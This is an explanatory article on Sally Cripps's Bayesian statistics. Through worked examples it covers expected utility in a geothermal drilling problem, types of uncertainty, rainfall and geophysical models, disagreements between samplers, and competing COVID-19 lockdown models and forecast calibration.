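# Sally Cripps's Bayesian statistics and the case for AI that accounts for its uncertainty

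## Who is Sally Cripps, and how does a Bayesian make a decision under uncertainty?

Sally Cripps is an Australian statistician and a professor at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS). She works in Bayesian statistics, in which researchers express what they do not know as probabilities and revise those probabilities when new data come in. With various co-authors, she has applied Bayesian methods to rainfall, underground rock, epidemics and social disadvantage. She has also said publicly that an artificial intelligence (AI) system that ignores or hides its uncertainty is irresponsible. This view comes from the Bayesian account of how to make a decision when a relevant fact is unknown.

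Cripps co-founded and co-directed the Centre for Translational Data Science at the University of Sydney, according to *Professor Sally Cripps*, a profile from ATN, a network of Australian universities. In August 2019 the Australian Research Council granted almost $4 million to a team led by Cripps towards an $11 million training centre called Data Analytics for Resources and Environments (DARE) (University of Sydney, *$4 million for data science research*, 2019). The centre opened in May 2021 with Cripps as director. At the launch, Cripps complained that many environmental decisions rest on little data and show "little appreciation" of the role of uncertainty (University of Sydney, *University launches ARC DARE Centre*, 2021). By that November Cripps was a research director at Data61, the digital arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, and described Bayesian statistics in an interview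 as a logically consistent way of reasoning through uncertain decisions (Donnellan, *Spotlight on Women in Tech*, 2021). In November 2022 UTS appointed Cripps to its new Human Technology Institute, which works on the responsible use and regulation of AI. The institute's *Our team* page lists Cripps as Director, Technology, and Professor.

### Whether to drill

In a 2023 lecture to students, Cripps's *Uncertainty* (2023), a toy problem carries most of the explanation. Hot granite lies four to five kilometres beneath the Cooper Basin in South Australia, and a company that drills into it can produce geothermal energy. Drilling costs $100 million. A well that strikes hot granite brings in $700 million, and a well that misses brings in nothing. The company has to choose a course without seeing the rock. (The real search in the basin used a much richer model, with many rock layers of unknown shape.)

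Statisticians usually write the unknown as the Greek letter θ (theta). Here θ is 1 if the site has hot granite and 0 if it does not. The prior is the set of probabilities the company gives to those two values before it sees new data. In geological records, about one site in 50 has hot granite, so the prior probability that θ = 1 is 0.02.

The company then analyses a core sample, a cylinder of rock from the site, and gets a result y, either positive (1) or negative (0). The likelihood is the probability of the observed result given a value of θ. The sample comes back positive with probability 0.95 if there is granite, and negative with probability 0.94 if there is none, so the chance of a false positive is 0.06.

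Suppose the result is positive. Bayes' rule turns the prior and the likelihood into a posterior, the updated probability for the unknown:

P(θ=1 | y=1) = P(y=1 | θ=1) × P(θ=1) / P(y=1)

The denominator is the overall chance of a positive result, from sites with granite and sites without:

P(y=1) = (0.95 × 0.02) + (0.06 × 0.98) = 0.019 + 0.0588 = 0.0778

So a positive result occurs about 7.8% of the time, and the posterior is 0.019 / 0.0778, or about 24%. Many people find that low for such an accurate test. Of 10,000 sites, 200 have granite, and 190 of those test positive. Another 588 of the 9,800 sites without granite also test positive, so only 190 of the 778 positive results come from sites that have it. A positive sample makes granite about twelve times more likely than before, but the odds are still about three to one against it.

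Whether 24% is enough depends on what the company stands to gain and lose. Bayesians call the worth of an outcome to the decision-maker its utility, and the expected utility of an action is that worth averaged over what might be true, weighted by probability. For drilling, with profit as the utility, Cripps rounds the posterior to 0.24 and gets

(0.24 × $600 million) + (0.76 × −$100 million) = $68 million

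Without the rounding, the figure is about $71 million. Not drilling is worth zero, so the company should drill, even though the well will probably be dry. Drilling breaks even at a probability of one in seven, the cost divided by the revenue, which is well below the 24% here.

| What the company knows | How often this happens | Chance of hot granite | Expected profit from drilling | Better choice |
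|---|---|---|---|---|
| No core sample | – | 2% | −$86 million | Do not drill |
| Positive sample | 7.8% | 24.4% | about $71 million | Drill |
| Negative sample | 92.2% | 0.1% | about −$99 million | Do not drill |

(In the lecture Cripps gives −$98 million for the negative sample, a small slip that alters nothing.)

The answer depends on the prior more than the accuracy of the test might suggest. If only one site in 100 had hot granite, a positive sample would raise the chance to about 13.8%, and the company should not drill, even though the same result justified drilling under the earlier prior. The answer also depends on the utility. Averaging dollars treats a $100 million loss as exactly cancelling a $100 million gain, which is reasonable for a large firm with many wells but not for a small one that a single dry well would ruin. Cripps calls utility "very subjective" and says that in a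 real drilling decision more than profit should count. The method leaves the choice of values to its users but requires them to write those values down.

### What the core sample is worth

Cripps next puts a price of $10 million on the core sample and asks whether the company should have paid it. Without the sample, the company would not drill and would earn nothing. With it, the company drills only after a positive result, which happens 7.8% of the time, and then expects to earn $68 million. The sample is therefore worth 0.078 × $68 million, about $5.3 million, or $5.5 million without rounding. This is well below the price, so a company that knew all this in advance would neither sample nor drill.

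Even a perfect test would be worth only $12 million, because it would find granite one time in 50 and each find would earn $600 million. The actual sample is worth less, mostly because each false alarm leads the company to drill a dry well at a cost of $100 million. Missed granite reduces the sample's value much less, because the sample rarely misses any.

The general rule behind this arithmetic, as Cripps states it, is that information has no value to a rational decision-maker if no possible result would change their choice. Suppose a successful well brought in $400 million instead of $700 million. The company would then need a one-in-four chance of granite to break even, but a positive sample would still leave the chance at 24.4%, so the company would decline to drill whatever the sample showed. It would learn as much about the rock as before, but the information would be worth nothing.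 The Bayesian approach therefore doesn't value collecting more data or reporting uncertainty for its own sake. By this standard, an error bar is worth reporting when somebody might act differently after seeing it.

When evidence comes in pieces, a Bayesian uses the posterior from one piece as the prior for the next. Cripps's example is a real trial in which the defendant had tried to assassinate a world leader and pleaded insanity on the ground of schizophrenia. About 1.5% of people have the condition. A brain scan showed atrophy, which appears in 30% of people with schizophrenia and 2% of others, and this raises the probability that the defendant had schizophrenia from 1.5% to 18.6%. The defendant also had a sibling with schizophrenia. Cripps takes the chance of that as 10% if the defendant had the condition and 1.5% if not, which raises the probability from 18.6% to about 60%. The second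 step assumes that, once we know whether the defendant has schizophrenia, the scan result doesn't change the probability that the sibling has it. If brain atrophy ran in families for some other reason, the two pieces of evidence would overlap and 60% would be too high, but the calculation wouldn't reveal the error.

The rule of choosing the action with the highest expected utility has a formal defence. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage set out conditions for consistent preferences and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as if weighing outcomes by a single set of probabilities. *Empowering Bayes with sources of uncertainty* (2026) recounts that the theorem gave early Bayesian statistics a justification for treating probability as a personal degree of belief. It also treated alike two situations that John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight had each distinguished in 1921: risk,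 where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Both sides would accept the 2% for hot granite, since it comes from records of other sites. They disagree about cases without such records, where Savage's followers would still have the decision-maker assign a probability. Cripps's own case for the framework is more practical. Cripps agrees with the economist Herbert Simon that people are poor at holding many possible futures in mind at once, and argues that a procedure helps, while granting that rationality may be overrated.

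### Four kinds of uncertainty

In the drilling problem, the company knows every number except θ. Decision-makers seldom know that much in real problems. *Uncertainty* (2022), a paper Cripps wrote with Hugh Durrant-Whyte, then chief scientist of New South Wales, sorts what a decision-maker may not know into four kinds. A coin toss illustrates the first three.

- Inherent uncertainty, also called aleatoric, is the unpredictability that remains even when the model and its parameters are known. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot say how the next toss will land, and further tosses will not help.
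- Parameter uncertainty is not knowing the values of the quantities inside a given model, such as the coin's probability of heads. More tosses do help with this.
- Model uncertainty is not knowing which model describes the process that produced the data. The usual model of a coin takes each toss to be independent of the last, and for a coin that is a safe assumption. For most things people want to predict, several models are plausible.
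- Knowledge uncertainty is the authors' own addition. It covers cases in which no useful model exists, and often no data either. Their example is the damage that wild horses do in an Australian national park.

Parameter, model and knowledge uncertainty all come from a lack of information, and statisticians call such uncertainty epistemic. The first three kinds on the list were familiar long before 2022, and for those Bayes' rule has a place. A researcher puts a prior on each candidate model M and, within each model, a prior on its parameters θ. The data y then update both together:

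p(θ, M | y) = p(y | θ, M) × p(θ | M) × p(M) / p(y)

To predict some event E, the researcher averages over everything that is still unknown:

P(E | y) = Σ_M [ ∫ P(E | θ, M, y) p(θ | M, y) dθ ] p(M | y)

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. P(E | θ, M, y) is the chance of the event if the model and its parameters were known, and it represents the inherent uncertainty. The integral averages this chance over p(θ | M, y), the posterior for the parameters within one model, which represents the parameter uncertainty. The sum then averages over the models, weighting each by its posterior probability p(M | y), which represents the model uncertainty.

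Suppose a coin has landed heads eight times in ten tosses, and two models seemed equally likely beforehand. In the first, the coin is fair. In the second, it has an unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally probable. The chance of heads on the next toss is 0.5 under the first model and 0.75 under the second, after averaging over the possible biases given the ten tosses. The tosses also make the second model more likely, by about 67% to 33%. The full prediction is therefore (0.33 × 0.5) + (0.67 × 0.75), or about 0.67. An analyst who used only the likelier model would forecast 0.75, and one who took the coin's bias to be exactly the observed 80% would forecast 0.8. Each shortcut drops one term of the formula, and here each makes the forecast more confident than the evidence allows.

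The formula has no term for knowledge uncertainty. It sums only over models that somebody has written down, and Cripps and Durrant-Whyte point out that learning which of two models is more likely is of little use if both are wildly wrong. In the lecture, Cripps goes further, saying that probability cannot represent this fourth kind of uncertainty at all.

### Ordering soft drinks

The difference between inherent and parameter uncertainty matters in practice because only one of them yields to more data. In the *Uncertainty* lecture Cripps shows this with a beachside cafe that must decide how much soft drink to order for a day with a forecast of 26 degrees. The cafe sells more on hot days, and the model is a straight line:

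sales = β₀ + β₁ × temperature + error

The parameter β₁ is the number of extra drinks sold for each extra degree. The error term stands for everything else that affects sales, and Cripps assumes that it follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. With a few days of records, many different lines would fit the points fairly well, and this spread of possible lines is the parameter uncertainty. A forecast for a single day has to be wider still, because that day's sales will not fall exactly on the line even if the line is right. Cripps draws a 95% prediction interval that includes both the parameter uncertainty and this daily variation.

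When the records grow to a hundred observations, the spread of possible lines shrinks enormously and the scatter of sales around the line stays about where it was. The standard formula for a straight-line forecast shows why. If σ² is the variance of the error term and the cafe has n days of records, then on a day of average temperature the variance of the forecast is

σ² + σ²/n

The first part is inherent and does not depend on n. The second comes from uncertainty about the line. It adds 10% to the inherent variance with ten days of data, and 1% with a hundred. After that, even years of further records would hardly narrow the cafe's forecast for a single day. An owner who wants to avoid running out would do better to hold spare stock than to collect more data.

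More data cannot reduce the scatter around the fitted line, but a different model might. Cripps adds transformations of temperature to the equation, which let the line bend, and the scatter falls. But the cafe must now estimate more parameters from the same hundred observations, so the parameter uncertainty rises, and in Cripps's example the total uncertainty does not fall at all. Cripps takes this as a sign that the straight line was not such a bad model.

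The example also loosens the definition of inherent uncertainty, which Cripps and Durrant-Whyte describe as unpredictability that remains "even with perfect knowledge". In the lecture, it depends on the model, and a better model can explain some of it. The lecture's definition is more useful to anyone reading a forecast. If the cafe's records left out public holidays, the extra sales on those days would be part of the error term and look like chance. Adding a column for holidays might account for those sales, but more temperature readings would not.

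## How do Cripps's models of rainfall and rock represent what is unknown?

The cafe's sales model had three unknowns: the two coefficients of the line and the size of the daily scatter. Models of rainfall and underground rock have a hundred or more, and some of them are shapes, such as the surface where one layer of rock meets the next. Cripps has worked on both problems with other statisticians and geoscientists. In each case the posterior covers all the unknowns together. No formula exists for it, so the researchers approximate it with a long run of random samples.

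### Ninety years of rain

The monthly readings from a rain gauge form a time series, a sequence of measurements at regular intervals. Over the decades its average level may change, and so may its rhythm. Statisticians describe the rhythm with a spectrum, which divides the variance of the series among cycles of different lengths. In the Australian tropics a wet season follows a dry one every year, so the spectrum has a tall spike at the 12-month cycle. If rain fell with no pattern at all, the spectrum would be flat. Writing f(ω) for the height of the spectrum at frequency ω, in cycles per month, the total variance is

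σ² = 2 ∫ f(ω) dω, with ω running from 0 to ½

The upper limit is ½ because monthly data cannot reveal a cycle shorter than two months.

A single spectrum can describe a whole record only if its rhythm never changes. *AdaptSPEC*, by Rosen, Wood and Stoffer (2012), allows for change by dividing a series into segments, each with its own spectrum. The model treats the number of segments and their starting points as unknown. Its prior gives equal probability to every number of segments from one up to a maximum, and the data update those probabilities. *AdaptSPEC-X*, by Bertolacci, Rosen, Edward Cripps and Sally Cripps (2019), extends the method to many series at once, lets the mean change between segments as well, and handles missing readings. It was published in the *Journal of Computational and Graphical Statistics* in 2022.

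Within a segment, the model starts from the periodogram, which measures how strongly each cycle is present in the data. Its values I₁, I₂, … jump about from one frequency to the next, largely by chance, and the true spectrum is presumably smoother. The likelihood of a candidate spectrum f is approximately

log p(data | f) ≈ constant − ½ Σ [ log f(ω_k) + I_k / f(ω_k) ]

The I_k / f(ω_k) term penalises a curve that runs too low, and the log f(ω_k) term penalises one that runs too high. On its own, this likelihood would be highest for a curve that passes through every jagged point. The prior prevents such a fit by building the logarithm of the spectrum from a constant and a set of cosine waves (60 in the rainfall study), with faster waves likely to be smaller. The data determine how strongly this smoothing applies. Statisticians call the result a smoothing spline, and it makes the model nonparametric,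 since nobody has to choose the shape of the spectrum in advance.

One gauge gives limited evidence about its own past, and nobody can go back to 1920 for more readings. AdaptSPEC-X therefore lets sites share information. It contains up to 25 complete rainfall histories, each with its own segments, means and spectra, and each site follows one of them with a probability that depends on its longitude and latitude. To set those probabilities, the model uses a stick-breaking rule. Imagine a stick of length 1, which stands for the whole probability. At location u, history 1 takes a fraction v₁(u) of the stick, history 2 takes a fraction v₂(u) of what is left, and so on:

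π_h(u) = v_h(u) × [1 − v₁(u)] × … × [1 − v_{h−1}(u)]

With v₁ = 0.5 and v₂ = 0.6, history 1 has probability 0.5 and history 2 has 0.3, leaving 0.2 for later histories. The fractions vary smoothly across the map, so neighbouring sites have similar probabilities and tend to follow the same histories. The same rule gives estimates for places without a gauge. In principle the breaking could go on forever, but the authors found that using more than 25 pieces made no difference.

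Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) samples all these unknowns together. Each round of the chain revises the current guess piece by piece. It fills in the missing readings with random draws that fit the readings around them. It alters the segments of each history, sometimes adding or removing a boundary, and redraws the means and spectra. Then it reassigns sites to histories and updates the stick-breaking fractions. The rules for these random changes ensure that, in the long run, the chain visits each combination in proportion to its posterior probability. The probability that a site became drier between two dates is estimated by the share of samples in which it did. Averaging over samples also lets a model made of abrupt steps represent gradual change. Each sample jumps at a boundary, but if the boundary falls in different months in different samples, the average slopes.

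### Testing the rainfall model

Bertolacci and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with known answers. They generated 100 data sets, each with 100 series of 256 points, and deleted a tenth of the points. The series came from four groups, each with its own region of a square map. For three groups, the median squared error was below 0.02 for the estimated mean and below 0.08 for the log spectrum. The fourth group, which had only 8 of the 100 series and was surrounded by a larger group, had errors of 0.09 and about 0.3. Both groups had a mean of 1 in the first half of the record. In the second half, the small group's mean fell to −1 while the larger group's stayed at 1, and the model pulled its estimate for the small group towards the larger one.

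The authors regard this as good behaviour, since the model had little evidence that the small group existed. The error was also modest, since a squared error of 0.09 corresponds to a typical miss of 0.3, compared with a fall of 2. Sharing information helps at sites that resemble their neighbours but can mislead at sites that don't. The model ought to report wide uncertainty at such sites, but the simulation measured only how far the estimates were from the truth. It did not test whether the model was calibrated, meaning that its 95% intervals contained the true values about 95% of the time.

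In weekly measles records from 48 American states and the District of Columbia, the model also found a steep drop after 1963, when the United States licensed a vaccine, and another around 1980. The model included no information about vaccination. However, this was an easy test, because the 1963 drop is obvious in the raw records.

The Australian study used long, high-quality records from 151 sites. They cover the 1,078 months from September 1914 to June 2004, or 162,778 monthly values, of which 4,095 are missing. Each segment had to last at least five years. For four sites, the study reports the posterior probabilities of particular changes between January of one year and January of another.

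| Event | Southwest (site 10525) | Tropical north (site 14042) | Southeast (site 47053) | Southeast (site 69018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean lower in 1940 than in 1930 | 0.539 | 0.442 | 0.700 | 0.802 |
| Mean lower in 1940 than in 1950 | 0.915 | 0.980 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| Mean lower in 2004 than in 1990 | 0.878 | 0.906 | 0.975 | 0.942 |
| Mean lower in 2004 than in 1950 | 0.818 | 0.907 | 0.940 | 0.972 |
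| Variance lower in 2004 than in 1950 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.999 | 0.989 |

Australia had a major drought from 1937 to 1945. At all four sites, the model gives a probability above 0.9 that 1950 was wetter than 1940, but a much lower probability that rainfall had declined since 1930. In the north, a decline was slightly less likely than an increase.

The result for the northern site also conflicts with an earlier estimate. In a 2007 report on climate change for several Australian government agencies, Cai and colleagues estimated that rainfall in that area rose by around 40 mm per decade after 1950, but AdaptSPEC-X gives a probability of 0.907 that it fell. Bertolacci and colleagues note the disagreement without explaining it. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the report gave a trend over the period and the 0.907 compares its two ends. Much of the decline may have come late, since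 the probability that the site was drier in 2004 than in 1990 is almost the same, 0.906, and the last years of the record fall in the Millennium drought, which began in 1996. Another possibility is that the gauge gradually began to catch less rain, which the model would treat as a drier climate because it has no term for measurement error.

The model's estimates for the other sites agree with the report to varying degrees. At site 47053 the model estimates a decline in rainfall of 1 to 16 mm per decade (the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile), which includes the report's 10 to 15. At site 69018 the range is 6 to 42, below the report's 50. In the southwest the report gives a decline of 20 to 30 mm per decade, while the model gives a probability of only 0.818 that there was any decline.

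The decline in variance is the most certain long-term result in the table, but it does not necessarily mean that heavy rainfall became less common. Other researchers have found that it became relatively more common, and Bertolacci and colleagues suggest that different definitions of variability could explain the contrast. Their variance includes the difference between wet and dry seasons, because each segment has one mean for all months of the year. A weaker wet season would therefore reduce the variance even if individual storms became more intense. Monthly averages also largely hide a single day's downpour.

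### Rock under the Cooper Basin

All the probabilities in the table depend on the model's assumptions and on the chain having run for long enough. Researchers examined both conditions in the Cooper Basin, the setting of Cripps's drilling example. Between 2012 and 2014 the research organisation National ICT Australia and its partners built software for the real search. *Distributed Bayesian Geophysical Inversions* (McCalman, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2014) describes the software, and *A Bayesian Inference Tool for Geophysical Joint Inversions* (Beardsmore, Durrant-Whyte and colleagues, 2016) uses it to map the probability of granite hotter than 270 °C beneath the Moomba region. Cripps was not an author of either paper, but she is the last-named author of *Efficiency and robustness in Monte Carlo sampling for 3-D geophysical inversions* (Scalzo, Kohn and colleagues, 2019), which reran the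 problem under different settings.

The model covers a block of ground 35 km long, 35 km wide and 12 km deep. It has six layers: four thin ones of sedimentary rock, then granite, then older basement rock. Each rock property, such as density or magnetic susceptibility, has a single value throughout a layer. The boundary between two layers is a smooth surface through a grid of control points, with four points for each of the simpler layers and 49 for the top of the granite. In total, 101 numbers describe the block. The prior for the depths comes from geologists' interpretations of seismic surveys, and the prior for the rock properties from laboratory tests on 115 core samples. The prior also completely excludes some geology, such as layers that fold back over themselves.

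The likelihood uses physical equations, called forward models, to predict what instruments at the surface would read given a complete description of the rock. Denser rock strengthens gravity, magnetic minerals alter the magnetic field, and electrical resistivity affects the natural electric and magnetic signals that a magnetotelluric survey records. The likelihood is high when the predictions are close to the actual readings. Inferring the rock from the readings is harder than predicting the readings from the rock, because each reading reflects a large volume of ground and many different arrangements of rock would produce nearly the same readings.

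To sample from the posterior, the chain proposes a change from the current geology θ to a new one θ′. For proposals that are equally likely in either direction, it accepts with probability

min{ 1, [p(y | θ′) p(θ′)] / [p(y | θ) p(θ)] }

The chain always accepts a more probable geology, and accepts one that is half as probable 50% of the time. If it rejects the proposed geology, it counts the current one again. Only the ratio of the two geologies' probabilities matters, so the hard-to-compute denominator of Bayes' rule, p(y), cancels out.

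Small steps work badly when the posterior has two separate peaks, because the chain must cross the improbable region between them. For the density of the third layer there were two such peaks. The software deals with this by parallel tempering, which runs several copies of the chain on altered versions of the posterior:

p_β(θ | y) ∝ p(y | θ)^β × p(θ)

With β = 1 this is the true posterior, and as β approaches 0 the data lose their influence, leaving only the prior. Suppose the likelihood between two peaks is a million times lower than at the peaks. With β = 0.25, it is only about 32 times lower, so a chain can easily move from one peak to the other. Neighbouring copies occasionally swap their current geologies, so a peak found by a copy with a lower β can reach the copy with β = 1. Only samples from that copy are used to estimate the posterior. Scalzo and colleagues ran four sets of eight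 copies.

### When samplers disagree

A sampler's rule for proposing steps affects how quickly it explores the posterior, but should not affect the final answer. Scalzo and colleagues compared three rules on the same data with the same prior and likelihood.

- A simple random walk takes steps of the same average size in every direction, after allowing for the different units.
- An adaptive random walk adjusts the size and direction of its steps to fit the places it has already visited.
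- The preconditioned Crank–Nicolson rule mixes the current geology with a fresh draw from the prior, so its steps respect the links that the prior makes between neighbouring depths.

The three samplers gave clearly different posteriors for the density of the third layer. The simple random walk moved between the two peaks, but the share of time it spent on each varied from run to run. The adaptive walk never reached the high-density peak. The Crank–Nicolson sampler covered the full range after about 70,000 samples. In their 2022 paper, Cripps and Durrant-Whyte say the three posteriors should in theory have been identical, and conclude that some of the chains, perhaps all, had not converged.

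Scalzo and colleagues describe the results across the whole problem as "roughly similar", and the general outline of the granite was much the same in each run. That outline matters more to a company choosing a drilling site than the density of one sedimentary layer. But the samplers also gave different levels of uncertainty about the granite. The researchers measured this uncertainty in bits, where 0 means certainty and 1 means even odds, and averaged it over the rock below 3.5 km. The simple random walk gave 0.79, the Crank–Nicolson sampler 0.66 and the adaptive walk 0.57. The adaptive walk, which gave the lowest uncertainty, was the sampler that had missed a peak. In longer runs with more copies, the figures moved closer together, to 0.68, 0.62 and 0.61.

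Such errors are hard to spot from a single result. Successive samples were so alike that the chain needed about 10,000 steps to produce an effectively independent one, so a million steps yielded only about a hundred. The usual check is to run several chains from different starting points and see whether they agree. This exposes chains stuck in different places but cannot reveal a peak that none of them has found. Even after more than 1,000 hours of processor time, the adaptive walk had not converged.

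### When the assumptions change

Even a perfect sampler gives the posterior for only one set of assumptions. Cripps and Durrant-Whyte illustrate this by replacing the Gaussian (normal) distribution for sensor errors with a Cauchy distribution, which makes extreme errors far more common. A Gaussian error is more than four units of scale from zero about once in 16,000 readings, and a Cauchy error about once in six.

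The original model assumed Gaussian errors of unknown variance and put a prior on that variance. Averaging over the prior gives a Student's t distribution, which already has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Under that distribution, a gravity reading would have an error larger than four units of scale about once in 400. Scalzo and colleagues then chose a much vaguer prior for the variance, the same for every instrument, which in effect assumed little about how noisy the instruments were. Averaging over this prior gives a Cauchy distribution.

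This change increased the typical mismatch with the gravity readings by a factor of 1.5 to 2 and reduced the mismatch with the magnetic readings by a factor of 3 to 4. On the map, a bridge of granite now ran from the main body to the eastern edge of the block, and granite in the northwest corner became less certain. The two peaks for the third layer's density moved further apart. Although the assumption about the instruments was vaguer, average uncertainty about the deep granite fell from 0.66 to 0.47 bits, mainly because the change made granite at greater depth more probable.

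Without seismic readings in the model or better knowledge of the noise, Scalzo and colleagues could not tell how much these differences should worry a user. Cripps and Durrant-Whyte see it as an advantage that the assumptions in a Bayesian model are explicit, because anyone can change one and see what happens. This helps, but somebody has to think of the right assumption to change and do another long run. The uncertainty reported from each run covered only what could vary under that run's assumptions.

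The researchers also loosened the prior on the rock. When they removed the information from the core samples, the model still identified the granite, but with more uncertainty. When they instead let the depths of the layers vary by about 3 km, the model gave no reliable information about granite at 3.5 km, and average uncertainty rose to 0.90 bits, close to the maximum. Gravity and magnetic readings give little information about how deep a body of rock lies, so the original map depended heavily on the seismic interpretations in its prior. Beardsmore and colleagues had reported that their map correlated well with an independent one from Geoscience Australia, the national geological agency. That map also relied heavily on seismic data, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

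## How should people decide when the models disagree or do not exist?

In the Cooper Basin, changing the assumed sensor errors altered part of the map of the granite. Governments faced the same problem in 2020 when they wanted to know which measures had slowed COVID-19, because the answer depended on the model. Cripps and several co-authors studied the disagreement between models, and Cripps has also worked on problems for which hardly any model exists.

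### Two models of one epidemic

In 2020 Seth Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in *Nature* that government measures had averted 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries, with an interval of 2.8 to 3.5 million. In their model, lockdown was by far the most effective measure. The same team used a different model for the United States. Cripps, with Chin, Ioannidis and another colleague, ran both models on the European data in *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19* (2020).

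The two models share a core, which the Imperial team set out in general form in *Semi-Mechanistic Bayesian modeling of COVID-19 with Renewal Processes* (Bhatt, Ferguson and colleagues, 2020). The main unknown is the reproduction number R_t, the average number of people one infected person infects at time t. An epidemic grows when R_t is above 1 and shrinks when below 1.

infections on day t = R_t × Σ_s (infections on day s) × g(t − s)

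deaths on day t = α × Σ_s (infections on day s) × π(t − s)

Here g gives the probabilities for the delay between one infection and the next, π does the same for the delay between infection and death, and α is the share of infections that end in death. Because the delays vary from person to person, one day's deaths come from infections on many earlier days. Quite different histories of R_t can therefore produce similar death counts.

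The models differ in what can change R_t. In the European model, which I will call the measures model, R_t starts at R₀ and falls only when a government acts:

R_t = R₀ × exp(−Σ a_k I_k)

I_k is 1 while measure k is in force and 0 otherwise, and a_k is the strength of its effect. A further term lets the effect of the last measure vary between countries. If frightened people stayed at home a week before lockdown, this model could only attribute the fall in infections to one measure or another. The American model, or mobility model, omits the measures. Its R_t depends on Google data on visits to places such as shops, stations and workplaces, plus a term that drifts from week to week. To judge a lockdown, the analyst checks the value of R_t when the lockdown began.

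| Country | Measures model: R_t the day before lockdown | Measures model: R_t at lockdown | Mobility model: R_t at lockdown (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 2.42 | 0.40 | 0.50 (0.27–0.79) |
| Germany | 3.68 | 0.73 | 1.02 (0.68–1.47) |
| United Kingdom | 3.39 | 0.68 | 1.11 (0.75–1.60) |
| Spain | 4.29 | 0.67 | 1.78 (1.22–2.42) |
| Belgium | 4.30 | 0.90 | 4.83 (3.47–6.45) |

These figures use data up to 5 May 2020. Under the measures model, lockdown cut R_t by about 80% on average. Under the mobility model, R_t was already below 1 in four of the ten countries that locked down, and between 1 and 1.3 in three more. Chin and colleagues added Greece, the Netherlands and Portugal, where R_t was at or below 1 by the time of lockdown under the mobility model.

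The mobility model also fitted the deaths better. It scored 5,627 on the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, against 5,658 for the measures model and 5,634 for a third model that combined mobility with all the measures. The criterion estimates how well a model would predict new data, and lower scores are better. A common rule weights each model in proportion to exp(−score/2), which would give the mobility model about 97% of the weight and the measures model almost none. An average over the three would therefore hide nearly all of the disagreement. But the score only estimates how well a model predicts deaths, and a model can do that well while being wrong about what prevented them.

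The mobility results are also weaker evidence against lockdown than they look. We cannot infer from an R_t of 0.9 on the day of a lockdown what R_t would have been three weeks later without one, since people might have started going out again. The mobility model was also not robust. When Chin and colleagues extended the data to 12 July and included the three extra countries, its estimate for Belgium on the day of lockdown fell from 4.83 to 1.43, and the two 95% intervals do not overlap. In the combined model, with the data to May, the interval for the lockdown coefficient ran from −0.23 to 4.25, which corresponds to anything from an 11% rise in R_t to a 97% fall if nothing else changes. With the extended data, the interval excluded zero.

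The December 2020 preprint concluded that "claimed benefits of lockdown appear grossly exaggerated". The version Chin and colleagues (2021) published in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* says instead that the effects are uncertain and depend heavily on the model. The evidence supports the published wording much better.

### The other side of the dispute

The Imperial team does not appear to have published a reply that names the paper, but its analysis from the same month supports the opposite conclusion. Bhatt and colleagues estimated R_t in the 11 countries without information about measures or mobility, then tested how well measures and mobility explained those estimates, separately and together. Measures alone did almost as well as both together, falling short by 5.2 points with a standard error of 4. Mobility alone fell short by 566 points. Lockdown had the largest effect whether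 or not the regression included mobility.

Part of the conflict probably comes from the drift term in Chin and colleagues' mobility model, which can absorb any change in R_t that mobility does not explain. The Imperial regression had no similar term. In addition, one comparison assessed the fit to deaths and the other the fit to an estimated R_t. Both groups agree that measures and mobility moved so closely together that their effects are hard to separate.

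Bhatt and colleagues also estimated how much of lockdown's effect came through reduced mobility. They report a reduction in R_t of 18.3%, with a 95% interval from 12.2% to 44.4%, and an 89.6% probability that the effect was above zero. These figures are inconsistent, because a 95% interval wholly above zero implies a probability of at least 95%. The lower end was probably −12.2%, which would make this part of the effect uncertain too.

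Whether an estimate appears robust depends on which models an analyst compares. Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?*, found earlier estimates "remarkably robust" to changes in the data and the epidemiological assumptions. They focused on models that allow for random noise in transmission, so other kinds of model could still give different estimates.

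A later study that Cripps co-wrote, *Uncertainty and Inconsistency of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Intervention Effects* (Müller, Padberg and colleagues, 2025), reanalysed Germany's official evaluation of its measures with nine statistical methods. The official analysis had treated its errors on successive days as independent, but they were strongly correlated. Several methods that allowed for the correlation gave much wider intervals. Only a few of the many measures, such as restrictions in public spaces, had a clear association with slower spread, and even their effects were very uncertain. The effect of vaccination was much easier to detect. Comparing many methods is more useful to a government than comparing two models, because it shows which conclusions depend on the choice of method.

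Neither COVID-19 study included a decision analysis. Under expected utility, disagreement about lockdowns matters only if some plausible answer would change the choice, which depends on the harm lockdowns do as well as the deaths they prevent. Chin and colleagues suggest that a modest benefit might not outweigh the harm, but they do not put the two on a common scale.

### Were the 95% intervals right?

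Anyone can check a forecast of tomorrow's deaths by waiting a day, whereas nobody can observe how many people would have died without a lockdown. In *Learning as We Go* (2020), Marchant, Samia and colleagues, again including Cripps, checked next-day forecasts from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research institute whose forecasts were mentioned at White House press conferences. Each forecast included a 95% interval for the number of deaths in each state. If the intervals were calibrated, about 5% of the actual counts should have fallen outside them.

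| Date of next-day forecast (2020) | Counts inside the interval | Below it | Above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | 27% | 47% | 26% |
| 31 March | 33% | 16% | 51% |
| 1 April | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| 2 April | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| 4 April (revised model) | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| 17 April | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 29 April | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| 2 May (major revision) | 45% | 47% | 8% |

In the first four days, between 51% and 76% of the counts fell outside the 95% intervals. Forecasts made one day ahead were often no better than those made two or three days ahead. The revised models of April came much closer to 95% coverage, mainly because their intervals were far wider, and their central forecasts had not improved. The major revision in May narrowed the intervals again, and coverage fell sharply.

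Reporting delays may account for some of the misses, though a planner who relied on the published intervals would have been misled whatever the cause. Many counts fell below the interval on Monday 30 March, and many were above it the next day. Health departments often report fewer deaths at weekends and catch up afterwards. Marchant and colleagues compared the forecasts with reported deaths and treated the model as a black box, so their study cannot separate this effect from errors about the epidemic.

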